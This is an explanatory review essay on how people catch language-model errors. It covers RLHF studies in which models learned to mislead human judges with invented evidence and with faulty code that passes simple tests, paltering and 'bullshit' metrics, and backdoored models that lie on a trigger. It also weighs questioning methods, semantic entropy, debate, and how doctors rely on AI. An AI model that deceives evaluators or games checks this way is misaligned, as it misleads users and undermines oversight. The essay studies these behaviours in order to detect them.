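| Judges' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

People approved more answers after the training, but hardly more of the answers were correct. The false acceptance rate rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first reading test and by 18.3 in programming. The paper's summary gives these increases as percentages, but the increases relative to the starting rates are about 59% and 62%. The researchers calculated the false acceptance rates only from questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise.

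Greater trust doesn't fully explain it either. In the first reading test, judges were wrong about the trained model's answers 58.5% of the time. The model was right about half the time, so someone who believed every answer would have been wrong only about half the time. The judges used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't making less effort.

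### What the misleading answers looked like

Before training, many of the model's arguments for wrong answers were easy to reject. One began in favor of answer A and ended in favor of answer B. Others cited evidence that had little to do with the question. After training, its arguments were more consistent. The model picked out parts of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, or invented more convincing evidence.

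For example, one question was about the effects of redirecting money to open-access journals. The original model chose the wrong answer and argued loosely that publishers would have more to invest. The trained model chose the same answer but supported it with supposed quotations full of figures, including a gain of $16 billion a year for the American economy. A judge who accepted this answer cited the statistics as a reason.

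People who look for contradictions therefore catch fewer errors after the training. The trained model also gave the specific details that people take as a sign of knowledge.

The trained model's faulty programs often passed all of the three to five tests a judge wrote, while the original model's usually failed the first. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so judges relied more on the tests, and they contained fewer of the mistakes judges looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. One of its faulty programs passed every test the judge tried but only 26.8% of the problem's official tests. The original model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests.

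Wen and colleagues also trained a model by rewarding answers that were actually correct. Its accuracy improved, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than further training itself.

The researchers also tried to detect the misleading programs automatically, by looking at the model's internal activity. The method was nearly perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on this one.

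### The dispute over the reading task

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code and found that the model could rarely have worked out the right answer in the reading task. During training, the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. In a check by GPT-4o, 86% to 89% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

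They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version of the reading task with the full passages, a newer model and an instruction to reason before answering. This time the model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. The original experiment resembles the last column of the invented example's table, because a model that can't find the right answer can gain approval only by becoming more persuasive. The rerun is closer to the column where correct answers replace the clumsy ones.

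Chandna and colleagues also tried the newer model with the shortened passages. Its accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall, and they conclude that reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing what the developer wants, had already disappeared. But they count it as reward hacking only if accuracy falls, which excludes a model that becomes more persuasive without becoming more accurate. Wen and colleagues' concern was that approval rose without a matching gain in accuracy.

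The critique includes a reply from the original researchers, who say that the reward model lacked information by design. They point out that raters with little time can't check a long article either, and that developers with limited computing power do shorten texts. They also say they never instructed the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions none of this. A reader commenting on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, adds that other researchers had cited the original paper as an example of what happens in ordinary training.

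The reply is somewhat convincing about the reward model, since a hurried rater may well judge an argument without reading the source. It is less convincing about the shortened passages, because a developer who wants correct answers would give the model the text it needs to find them.

The dispute is about how often ordinary training would produce a model like the one tested, not about whether people accepted more of the trained model's wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part with human judges, so their results don't show whether the errors left in their more accurate model were easier or harder to spot than before.

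The programming result is more secure. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. They also accept the general claim that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say it has already led commercial systems to mislead when the feedback came from users rather than paid raters.

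### Misleading without stating a falsehood

In those experiments, an answer was either right or wrong. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four forms of text that can mislead people even when nothing in it is false.

| Form | What it is | Example from GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent, appealing language without substance | "This red car combines style, charm, and adventure that captivates everyone." |
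| Paltering | True statements that mislead by leaving something out | "Historically, the fund has demonstrated strong returns", without mentioning its high risks |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid a firm claim | "Studies suggest our product may help improve results in some cases." |
| Unverified claims | Confident claims without evidence | "Our drone delivery system enables significant reductions in delivery time." |

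The shop assistants used to test the effects of training on approval came from an earlier study, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). A customer sees the prices of three products and asks the assistant which of them has a certain feature, such as a high-resolution screen. No people took part in the training. A larger language model played the customers and chose between pairs of conversations without finding out whether the purchase was good. As training went on, the simulated customers became more satisfied but made worse purchases.

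*Machine Bullshit* also introduces an index of indifference to truth, which compares what an assistant tells a customer with what the same model answers when asked directly. The researchers asked the model a multiple-choice question about whether the product had the feature, and recorded the probability *p* that it gave to "yes". Another model read the assistant's reply to the customer and recorded the claim *y*, which is 1 if the reply said that the product had the feature and 0 if it said that it didn't. The index is

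BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(q(1 − q)).

M₁ is the average of *p* when *y* is 1, M₀ is the average when *y* is 0, *s* is the standard deviation of *p*, and *q* is the share of claims for which *y* is 1. The correlation *r* lies between −1 and 1.

For example, suppose that *p* is 0.9 for two products and 0.1 for two others. An assistant that claims the feature only for the first two has an index of 0. If it also claims the feature for one of the others, the index is 0.42. If it claims the feature for one product from each pair, its claims are unrelated to *p* and the index is 1. An assistant that claims the feature only for the two products with the low *p* also has an index of 0, which fits Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit.

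Training on approval raised the index from 0.379 to 0.665. The assistant's claims, here those of a version of Llama 3, changed as follows.

| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |

The three situations were equally common in the test. Before training, when the assistant said that a product had the feature, its information confirmed this in 73% of cases. After training, the figure was 39%, barely above the 33% expected from claiming the feature at random, so a customer learned almost nothing from a "yes". The multiple-choice answers did not deteriorate in the same way, and Liang and colleagues conclude that the model still represented the facts but had become less committed to reporting them.

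All four forms of bullshit became more common in the shop, with the largest increases in paltering and unverified claims. Paltering also became more harmful. The researchers scored each purchase from −1 for an unsuitable product to 1 for the cheapest suitable one. Paltering was associated with a score 0.49 lower before training and 0.89 lower after training, when it became the most harmful of the four.

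In one conversation, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. The trained assistant recommended the cheapest vacuum without having information about its filter type, and pointed out that a corded vacuum can't run out of battery. Checking that statement would not have shown the customer whether the vacuum had a HEPA filter.

The effect was much smaller in a test with 100 other assistant roles, such as financial adviser and car salesman. Each form became more common by about 7 to 10 percentage points.

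A language model also did the labelling, and people found the same task hard. When 1,200 participants read a definition of one form of bullshit and decided whether a conversation contained it, their agreement with each other was between 0.03 and 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's labels matched the majority's view in 70 to 90% of cases, but the low agreement suggests that readers differ over whether a phrase is weasel words or reasonable caution.

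The paper also reports indices of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, which would mean that both models are almost completely indifferent to the truth. These figures are unreliable, partly because the test used only unfavourable facts, such as a fund's high risk. If a model recognises nearly all of them, its values of *p* will hardly vary, which can produce a low correlation even if the model reports the facts honestly. The printed correlations also don't fit the formula, since a correlation of −0.48 would give an index of 0.52, not 0.952.

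### Does this still apply to current models?

Developers now also train models on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as calculations or code that must pass tests. If the program reliably rejects false answers, a model gets no reward for making them more convincing. Results from Wen and colleagues' model trained on actual correctness suggest that this training should help, as does the accuracy that Chandna and colleagues' model gained when it could read the whole passage.

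But an automatic check can have the same weakness as a human rater. Wen and colleagues used an automatic check as the reward in their programming task, and the model learned to write faulty programs that passed simple tests. Checking the final answer also doesn't test the explanation that comes with it. And many questions people ask a chatbot, such as which fund to invest in or whether a symptom is serious, have no answer key, so developers still have to rely on someone's judgement.

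Current models also commonly reason at length before they answer, but this doesn't necessarily make them more candid. Liang and colleagues found that telling models to reason first increased empty rhetoric and paltering (misleading people with true statements). The increase also appeared in o3-mini, which OpenAI designed for reasoning, though o3-mini labelled all the answers, including its own.

None of these studies tested a model released in 2026. The models the researchers trained themselves had 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have. A more capable model can find more right answers, but it can also defend wrong ones more skilfully. Most likely, automatic checking reduces errors on questions with checkable answers, while human approval still shapes the answers to the rest. A developer could test this by having people judge the errors a current model makes before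 and after its training on approval.

### How human deceivers learn

Human deceivers also learn from feedback. A salesman notices which pitches work and repeats them, but he has far fewer listeners than a language model. The assistants in Liang and colleagues' shop learned from 10,000 comparisons. A salesman who serves five customers a day, 250 days a year, would need eight years to serve 10,000 customers.

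A salesman also gets worse feedback than a model in training. A customer who sees through him may leave politely without saying what gave him away, and people often discover a lie only long after hearing it. Training on approval scores every answer immediately. A model that has learned to fool people can also talk to millions of them, far more than one salesman could.

The comparison favours the model in one respect, because a salesman with regular customers learns from their complaints when he sells them an unsuitable television. Ordinary raters usually can't give a model this kind of feedback, because they judge its answers before anyone has acted on them.

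Liang and colleagues therefore had their simulated customers rate the assistant only after seeing how the purchase turned out. When a customer needed 8K resolution, an assistant trained the ordinary way claimed that two televisions had it, though neither did. An assistant trained on the later ratings said that none of the available televisions had it. In a separate test with real people, participants made better purchases with the second kind of assistant and were more satisfied.

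## Questioning the model

A reader who can't tell from the text whether an answer is true can ask the model another question. Investigators do the same with suspects, and psychologists have spent about twenty years developing ways to question people that make lies easier to catch. These methods exploit the difficulty of lying, since a liar has to invent an account, remember it and keep it consistent with what the investigator may already know. A model that gives a wrong date usually has none of these difficulties, so the same methods may not expose the error.

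### How questions expose liars

Liars often rehearse answers to the questions they expect, so an interviewer can ask unexpected ones. *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* (Parkhouse and Ormerod, 2018) describes an experiment in which pairs of people said they had eaten lunch together, but some of them were lying. The interviewers asked each person where the two had sat in relation to the front door. People who were there can remember this, but liars have to invent it, and two liars may invent different tables. *Detecting Deception within Small Groups* reports that comparing pairs' answers to unexpected questions separated liars from truth-tellers with 60 to 80% accuracy, while answers to expected questions didn't help.

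The method is less useful to an interviewer who has to decide on the spot. Parkhouse and Ormerod had 60 students carry out an errand on campus and another 60 pretend they had. Interviewers judged 48% of the students correctly when they asked only expected questions, 50% when they asked unexpected questions about planning the errand, and 65% when they asked about places and times. The 65% came from only 40 interviews and was not significantly better than guessing. The unexpected questions did help people who read the transcripts later.

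Another method is to ask for details that someone could check. A liar wants to give details to make his story convincing, but he fears that the investigator will check them. He may therefore say he was alone in his kitchen, while an honest suspect might mention taking the number 25 bus. In *The Verifiability Approach*, Palena, Caso and colleagues combined 20 comparisons covering 1,532 people and found that truth-tellers gave more checkable details than liars. The difference grows when the interviewer explicitly asks for such details.

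The best-supported method is to hold back evidence. An investigator who has camera footage of a suspect collecting a package at a station first asks him to describe his day in his own words. She then reveals what she has in stages, starting with a vague remark that someone saw him at the station. A liar tends to leave the station out and then change his story as he realises how much she knows, whereas an honest person has no reason to avoid the subject.

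The table gives the differences between liars and truth-tellers, in standard deviations, that *Verbal Lie Detection* (Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, 2022) reports. The last column converts each difference to an AUC, assuming the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| Method | What differs | Size of difference | Implied AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for checkable details | Truth-tellers give more | 0.42 | 0.62 |
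| Asking for checkable details | Truth-tellers give more | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Holding back evidence | Truth-tellers' accounts fit the evidence better | 1.06 | 0.77 |

These figures come from researchers who coded the statements, so they don't show how well an interviewer would do while listening. They may also be too high. Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, point out that the inventors of the checkable-details method took part in many of the studies with the largest effects. The only technique they recommend is holding back evidence, and they warn that innocent people sometimes contradict the evidence too, so a contradiction is a reason to investigate further.

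All of these methods assume a speaker who knows the truth and is trying to hide it. A model making an ordinary factual error isn't hiding anything, and it doesn't avoid details that someone could check. It also has no rehearsed story that an unexpected question could disrupt, since it composes every answer when asked. If the methods help with a model, it must be for other reasons.

### "Are you sure?"

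The easiest question to ask a model is whether it is sure. But models take back correct answers as well as wrong ones. Claude took back a correct reading of a visual illusion when Mishra questioned it. A user who treats a retraction as a sign of error, as an investigator would when a suspect changes his story, may therefore be misled.

Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, gave ten models classification tasks and then challenged their answers. The models changed their answers 46% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 17% on average.

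*SycEval* (2025), by Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, used stronger challenges, some citing supposed evidence, on questions about mathematics and medicine. ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro changed a wrong answer to a right one in 43.5% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7%. Although corrections were more common than new errors, a user who already knows the right answer doesn't need the correction, and a mistaken user can lead the model to repeat the mistake. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may change their answers less often when challenged.

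A retraction can mean little even when the model is fairly good at recognising its mistakes. Suppose 50 of a model's 1,000 answers are false, and when asked if it is sure, it retracts 80% of the false answers and 20% of the true ones. It then retracts 40 false answers and 190 true ones. Only 17% of the retracted answers were false, so a retraction is weak evidence of a mistake. Of the 770 answers the model stands by, 10 are false. That is an error rate of 1.3%, down from 5% for all the answers, so standing by an answer is good evidence that it is true. If the model stood by every answer, asking if it was sure would tell the user nothing about which answers were true.

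Holding back evidence therefore makes sense with a model too, though for a different reason. Investigators do it because a suspect who doesn't know what they know may contradict it, while a user does it so that the model can't simply agree with him. Someone who thinks a treaty dates from 1847 is better off asking when it was signed. If he asks "wasn't it 1847?" and the model says yes, he can't tell whether it would have given that year unprompted.

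### Reasons and sources

Asking a person how he knows something is often a good way to expose a bluff, because he may have no answer, but a language model can nearly always produce one. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied questions that models tended to answer with an immediate yes or no before giving reasons. When the answer was wrong, the model often invented facts to support it. For example, GPT-4 said that 9,677 was not prime because it was 13 times 745. In fact, 9,677 is prime, and 13 times 745 is 9,685.

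When the researchers showed the supporting claims to the models separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%. So the models could often identify their reasons as false, but had produced them anyway because the reasons had to fit an answer already given. Asking a model to justify its answer afterwards encourages false reasons in the same way.

Quotations have the same weakness. One user asked ChatGPT for passages from a long scanned document and, by his account, received almost entirely invented ones that matched what he hoped to find. When he insisted on real quotations, he got more inventions. Another user made the same request with the same document and got one short, genuine line. When he asked for longer passages, ChatGPT responded that it couldn't read the file. Pressing for more therefore exposed the problem in only one of the two conversations.

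The first user also found that models did better when he asked for sources and quotations at the start than when he asked for an opinion first and support for it later. This is one person's experience, but Zhang and colleagues' results suggest why it might be true in general. A model that gives its conclusion first has to find quotations that fit it, even where none exist, instead of basing the conclusion on quotations it has already given.

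Asking a model for sources first doesn't stop it from inventing them, particularly if it can't search for documents. Sources are useful mainly when the user looks them up.

### How confident is it?

Users can also ask the model for the probability that its answer is right. These percentages are somewhat informative but generally too high, as the APS column reported.

The confidence that models state can be far too high on difficult questions. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan, Gatti and colleagues collected expert-level questions and asked models to state their confidence in each answer. For every model in the original test, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was more than 70 percentage points. The researchers had kept only questions that leading models failed, which guaranteed low accuracy. The gap should be much smaller on everyday questions. But the models still reported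 high confidence on questions that were beyond them, where a user needs low confidence as a warning.

The wording of the question also matters. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's reported belief (how likely it says its answer is to be true) from its commitment (how firmly it says it could defend that answer if challenged). They asked three open-weight models for both after each answer, on tests that either told the models to give false answers or pressured them to mislead. The models tended to report more commitment than belief when their answers were deceptive.

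Reported belief was a better warning sign than commitment. Low reported belief identified deceptive answers with an AUC of up to 0.99 when the researchers had told the model to give a false answer, and up to 0.89 when they hadn't. The models still reported low belief in the same answer in a new conversation without the original instructions. Telling a model to sound persuasive could raise its commitment without raising its belief to match. In a separate test, people compared pairs of deceptive answers, and 78% of the time they said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment. So "How likely is it that this is factually correct?" is a better question for users to ask than "Can you defend that?", which measures something that makes people more likely to follow false answers.

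These results apply to deception, where the model's assessment of an answer differs from what it tells the user. In an ordinary error the two usually agree, because the model rates the false answer as likely to be true. An AUC of 0.99 for detecting instructed lies therefore doesn't mean users can find a wrong date this way. Asad and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever a message contained a particular trigger, such as a woman's name or an informal greeting. The method failed on some of these models, which reported high belief in their false answers, much as a model usually does in an ordinary error.

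### Asking again in a fresh conversation

Another way to find out whether a model is guessing is to ask the same question several times and compare the answers. A model picks its words partly at random, so its answers may differ if it has no good basis for any of them. Each attempt needs a new conversation, because otherwise the model can repeat its earlier answer. Detectives question suspects separately for the same reason, so that one can't repeat the other's story.

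Simply repeating an interview doesn't help much in catching a single human liar. Liars try to tell the same story each time, and *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* notes that earlier studies found them no less consistent across interviews than truth-tellers. In its own experiment, liars did contradict themselves more, but the interviewers had asked focused questions, demanded quick answers, let time pass between interviews and given no warning of the second. A model that starts a fresh conversation without access to its earlier ones has no story to remember, so the user doesn't need these techniques.

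For example, a user might ask for the birth years of two minor botanists, five times each.

| | Five answers | True year |
|---|---|---|
| First botanist | 1829, 1838, 1841, 1847, 1852 | 1841 |
| Second botanist | 1847, 1847, 1847, 1847, 1847 | 1849 |

Even a user who knows nothing about botany can conclude that at least four of the five answers about the first botanist must be false, but he can't tell which one is right, if any. The answers about the second botanist are all wrong, but they look reliable because they agree. Perhaps a popular reference book printed the wrong year and hundreds of websites copied it. Asking fifty more times would probably only make the user more confident in the error.

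Researchers have automated the test. One version, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread. If *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The five different years give an entropy of 2.32 bits, and the five identical ones give 0. Four matching answers and one different one would give 0.72. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested the method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* and reported an average AUC of 0.79 across several models and sets of questions. They aimed it at arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, and said it would not catch errors a model makes consistently.

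*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (July 2026) shows how badly the test can do when errors are consistent. Its Scientist QA questions give a description that fits two similar scientists, then add a fact that rules one of them out. One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs lecture and became a foreign member of the Royal Society, but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model has to choose between Edward Witten, the correct answer, and Albert Einstein, who won the prize.

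The researchers tried semantic entropy and a similar method, SelfCheckGPT, which checks whether a model's other attempts support its first answer. On questions where a small Llama model had learned both relevant facts, the AUC was 0.59 for SelfCheckGPT and 0.52 for semantic entropy. The model's errors were often confident, so it tended to choose the same wrong scientist again.

Repeating the question is also a weaker test when there are only two possible answers. A model choosing between two names at random would give the same name all five times in one of every 16 sets, on average. With birth years, five matching guesses would be very unlikely. The Scientist QA figures come from one small model and deliberately confusing questions, so they don't show that repetition is useless elsewhere. A sensible user would distrust answers that vary and treat agreement as only mild reassurance. Asking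 a different company's model reduces the risk of a shared error but doesn't remove it, because models from different families gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions in the medical genetics test.

### Asking a different question

The Scientist QA experiment also suggests a better follow-up question. Besides asking who the physicist was, the researchers asked in separate conversations whether Einstein had won the Nobel Prize in Physics and whether Witten had. They also asked larger models these questions, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without web search.

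The models chose the wrong scientist in 2.5 to 37% of cases, depending on the model and how much it reasoned first. Even then, they could often give the facts needed to choose correctly. With little reasoning, Claude chose wrongly on 24% of the questions, and in 61% of those cases it answered both of the separate questions correctly. A user who asked both questions in those cases would have seen that the answers contradicted Claude's choice.

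Both separate answers were wrong in only about 1% of Claude's errors, which would have made the wrong choice look right. In the remaining 38% or so, one answer was right and the other wrong, so the answers together implied that the deciding fact was true of both scientists or of neither. A user could tell from this that something was wrong, but not which scientist was the right choice. When Claude had chosen correctly, its separate answers supported the choice about 81% of the time, so the user would have had a false alarm in the other 19% or so.

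Asking the model a short factual question separately is the nearest equivalent to asking two diners where they sat. The unexpected question works on the diners because they have to improvise, while the short question works on the model because it leaves out whatever led the model astray in the long one. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that models rejected their own false reasons when shown them separately.

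The researchers haven't tested whether ordinary users can do this. The questions in Scientist QA include the deciding fact, so it is easy to see what to ask. Elsewhere, the user has to work out which facts the answer depends on. The method also needs an answer with parts to examine. "The battle was in 1643" has almost none, although the user could ask who commanded each side and whether those commanders were alive that year.

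### Letting two models argue

Someone who doesn't know what to ask could leave the questioning to another model. In experiments on debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers hope that pointing out a flaw in a false argument is easier than hiding one.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate helps judges answer questions about long stories they can't read. Two language models that could read the story argued for different answers, one right and one wrong, and could quote from it. A program marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. For weaker models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

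Comparing debate with no help at all overstates the benefit of having an opponent, because even a single adviser can pass on useful information. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) compared debate with questioning a single expert, using people as the debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after questioning a single expert, who argued for the right answer half the time. Questioning a single expert is closer to ordinary chatbot use, so the difference of ten percentage points is a better estimate of how much an opponent helps.

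Other results are weaker. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues found in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) that people did about equally well with and without short arguments. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate beat a single adviser throughout, but it clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. When everyone had the same information, as with mathematics problems, the results were mixed. Stronger debaters also improved the judges' accuracy less than in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

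In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change. People were up to ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with a single adviser. Debate helped people with mainstream views on the subject more than it helped sceptics.

An opponent therefore seems to help a human judge most when the opponent has information the judge lacks and can point to something the judge can check. The marked quotations in Khan and colleagues' debates served this purpose. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, one judge accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had invented. An opponent could have told him that the statistics weren't in the passage, and he could have searched for them to confirm it.

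A user can imitate a debate by opening a second conversation and asking for the best case against the first answer. A model will usually produce one whether the answer is right or wrong, so the objection is useful only if it includes a specific fact that the user can check. In the experiments, one of the two answers was also always correct, but in ordinary use both may be wrong, and two models that share a mistake won't correct each other.

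## What expertise and familiarity with the subject add

A debate opponent helps a judge most when it has information the judge doesn't. A reader who knows the subject already has some of that information and may not need the opponent. People who use language models at work often know the subject, and they may be the only ones who check what the model wrote.

### Three kinds of knowledge

A reader may already know the right answer, know the field well enough to sense that something is wrong, or know how language models tend to fail. People call all three expertise, but each helps the reader catch different errors.

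Suppose a model writes that an adult can safely take 5 grams of paracetamol every four hours. A pharmacist knows that the usual limit is 4 grams a day, so she rejects the answer however well it reads. But people seldom ask questions they can already answer, so this kind of knowledge matters more when a model writes something longer, such as a summary or a draft letter, and the reader happens to know some of the facts in it. Outdated knowledge can also mislead the reader.

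Knowing the field helps a reader judge answers she couldn't have given herself. A nurse who has never used a drug still knows that children's doses usually depend on their weight, so she would question an answer that gave one dose for every child. She would probably not notice a dose that was a fifth too high, because it would look plausible. A language model writes what is likely to come next, so many of its errors look plausible to people who know the field.

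Readers who know how models fail have a better idea of what to check. Someone who has heard that models invent references can look up the references in an answer about Byzantine coinage without knowing anything about coins. But they can't tell which references are false from this knowledge alone.

A specialist may know less about a question than her job suggests. A heart surgeon who asks about a rash is almost a layperson on that subject, but she may read the answer with a doctor's confidence. Most studies record people's profession or years of experience, not whether they knew the facts in question.

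Readers also have to recall what they know at the right moment. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered two, although they knew that the ark was Noah's. Moses is similar enough to Noah that the question seems right, and it directs attention to the number. A model's answer can likewise contain a detail that is wrong but similar to the right one, in a part of the sentence that the reader isn't thinking about.

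### Scientists reading about their own papers

Users tend to think they can judge a model on subjects they know. Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025), in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, interviewed 25 people about ChatGPT and report that most could assess its accuracy when they were familiar with the subject, while others relied on outside checks. But interviews can only show how well people think they judge accuracy, because users can't mention errors they missed.

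Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, had ten scientists and engineers question a language model about their own papers. The participants had 10 to 45 years of research experience, and each chose three papers and asked 12 questions about them. Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B, a fairly small model, answered using passages from the papers. The participants read the answers for the first time in front of the researchers, thinking aloud and noting any shortcomings, so they were looking for errors but had not been told which kinds to expect. Afterwards they went through a checklist of error types.

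| Kind of error | Scientists who noted it without the checklist | Scientists who noted it with the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood what the paper says | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong details in a broadly correct answer | 8 | 2 |
| Missed the paper's main point | 8 | 1 |
| Invented page, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented citation details, such as authors or journals | 1 | 8 |

The numbers in the right-hand column are probably low in the first three rows because many scientists had already noted these errors. In the paper's table, eight scientists found invented citation details with the checklist, but the text mentions only five.

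The scientists were good at catching errors of substance. One got an answer from the model that listed reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion as the ways a diffractive optic works. He pointed out that it works by diffraction, as its name indicates. Another asked about a safety system's benefits in "nominal operation", and the model's answer didn't reflect that the system has none, because it engages only in a crash. A reader outside these fields might have accepted both answers.

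Subject knowledge also helps people notice what an answer leaves out. When one scientist asked how diffractive optics are made, the model described their properties and uses. He said none of this was wrong, but it didn't answer his question. Other answers ignored a whole section of a paper or missed its central argument. The scientists worried that people who hadn't read the paper closely would never notice.

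The only scientist who noticed an invented citation detail without the checklist did so by chance, because the mistake was in their own name. The paper doesn't say how many false citations each scientist saw, so we can't conclude that experts miss nine out of ten. The scientists also used the checklist second, which gave them more time to find errors with it. Even the author of a paper has to look up some citation details, since nobody knows every article's identification number by heart.

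Still, the scientists could probably have recognised many of the false authors and journals if they had thought about them. They seem to have read the answers as they would a colleague's, concentrating on the science and trusting the references. That is reasonable with a colleague, who usually copies references from a real list.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medicine has some of the best evidence on how professionals handle a model's mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 16 multiple-choice questions to each of 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. After answering a question, the doctors saw the answer of a system built on Meta's Llama 4 Scout and the sources it cited, and could then change their own answer. The researchers asked them to rate whether the sources supported the system's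 answer, whether or not they believed it. This directed the doctors' attention to the sources, but nobody asked them to look for errors.

The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, a doctor was right at first and the system was wrong. The doctors kept the right answer in 31 of these (65%) and abandoned it in 17. Their choice depended strongly on whether they thought at least one source supported the system's answer.

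| | Doctor saw a supporting source | Doctor saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong at first, system right: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right at first, system wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The sources may not have caused all of this difference. The doctors judged which sources were supportive themselves, and a wrong answer that appeared to have support was probably more plausible in other ways too. The lower row is also based on only 48 cases.

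Trusting an answer with a supporting source was sensible on the whole. The table includes 144 cases in which the doctor saw such a source and either the doctor or the system was right, but not both, and the system was right in 121 of them. A doctor who always switched to the system's answer would have gained 121 right answers and lost 23, whereas the actual doctors gained 93 and lost 15. Trusting these answers can still lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis, which may harm the patient.

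The published counts also imply that the system was right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5%), so the doctors would have scored higher by accepting all its answers. Their own first answers were right in 73% of the cases where the system was right, but in only 52% of the 92 cases where it was wrong. The doctors and the system tended to fail on the same questions, which makes an expert's check least reliable when the model is wrong. In the 44 cases where the system's answer and the doctor's first answer were both wrong, no doctor went on to find the right answer.

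*Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) reports that doctors' scepticism about language models often comes from not seeing the evidence behind a diagnosis, and concludes that they are unlikely to accept a model's answers in high-risk situations without a transparent justification. Requiring a justification may not protect them, because a model can also supply one for a wrong answer. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors resisted wrong answers much less when these seemed to come with a justification.

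*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol for a trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six invented patients and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Half got GPT-4o's unmodified recommendations, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of each group used the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

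*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the flawed advice, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with unaltered advice, the second group was right in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. Wrong advice made the doctors less accurate, but they often still reached the right diagnosis, either despite the advice or without consulting it.

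The 14-point gap is between doctors who received flawed advice and doctors who received good advice. KAUST's announcement of a talk on this research, *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), wrongly describes it as a loss relative to unassisted doctors. Some of the gap may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than harm from the errors, so the trial can't establish whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

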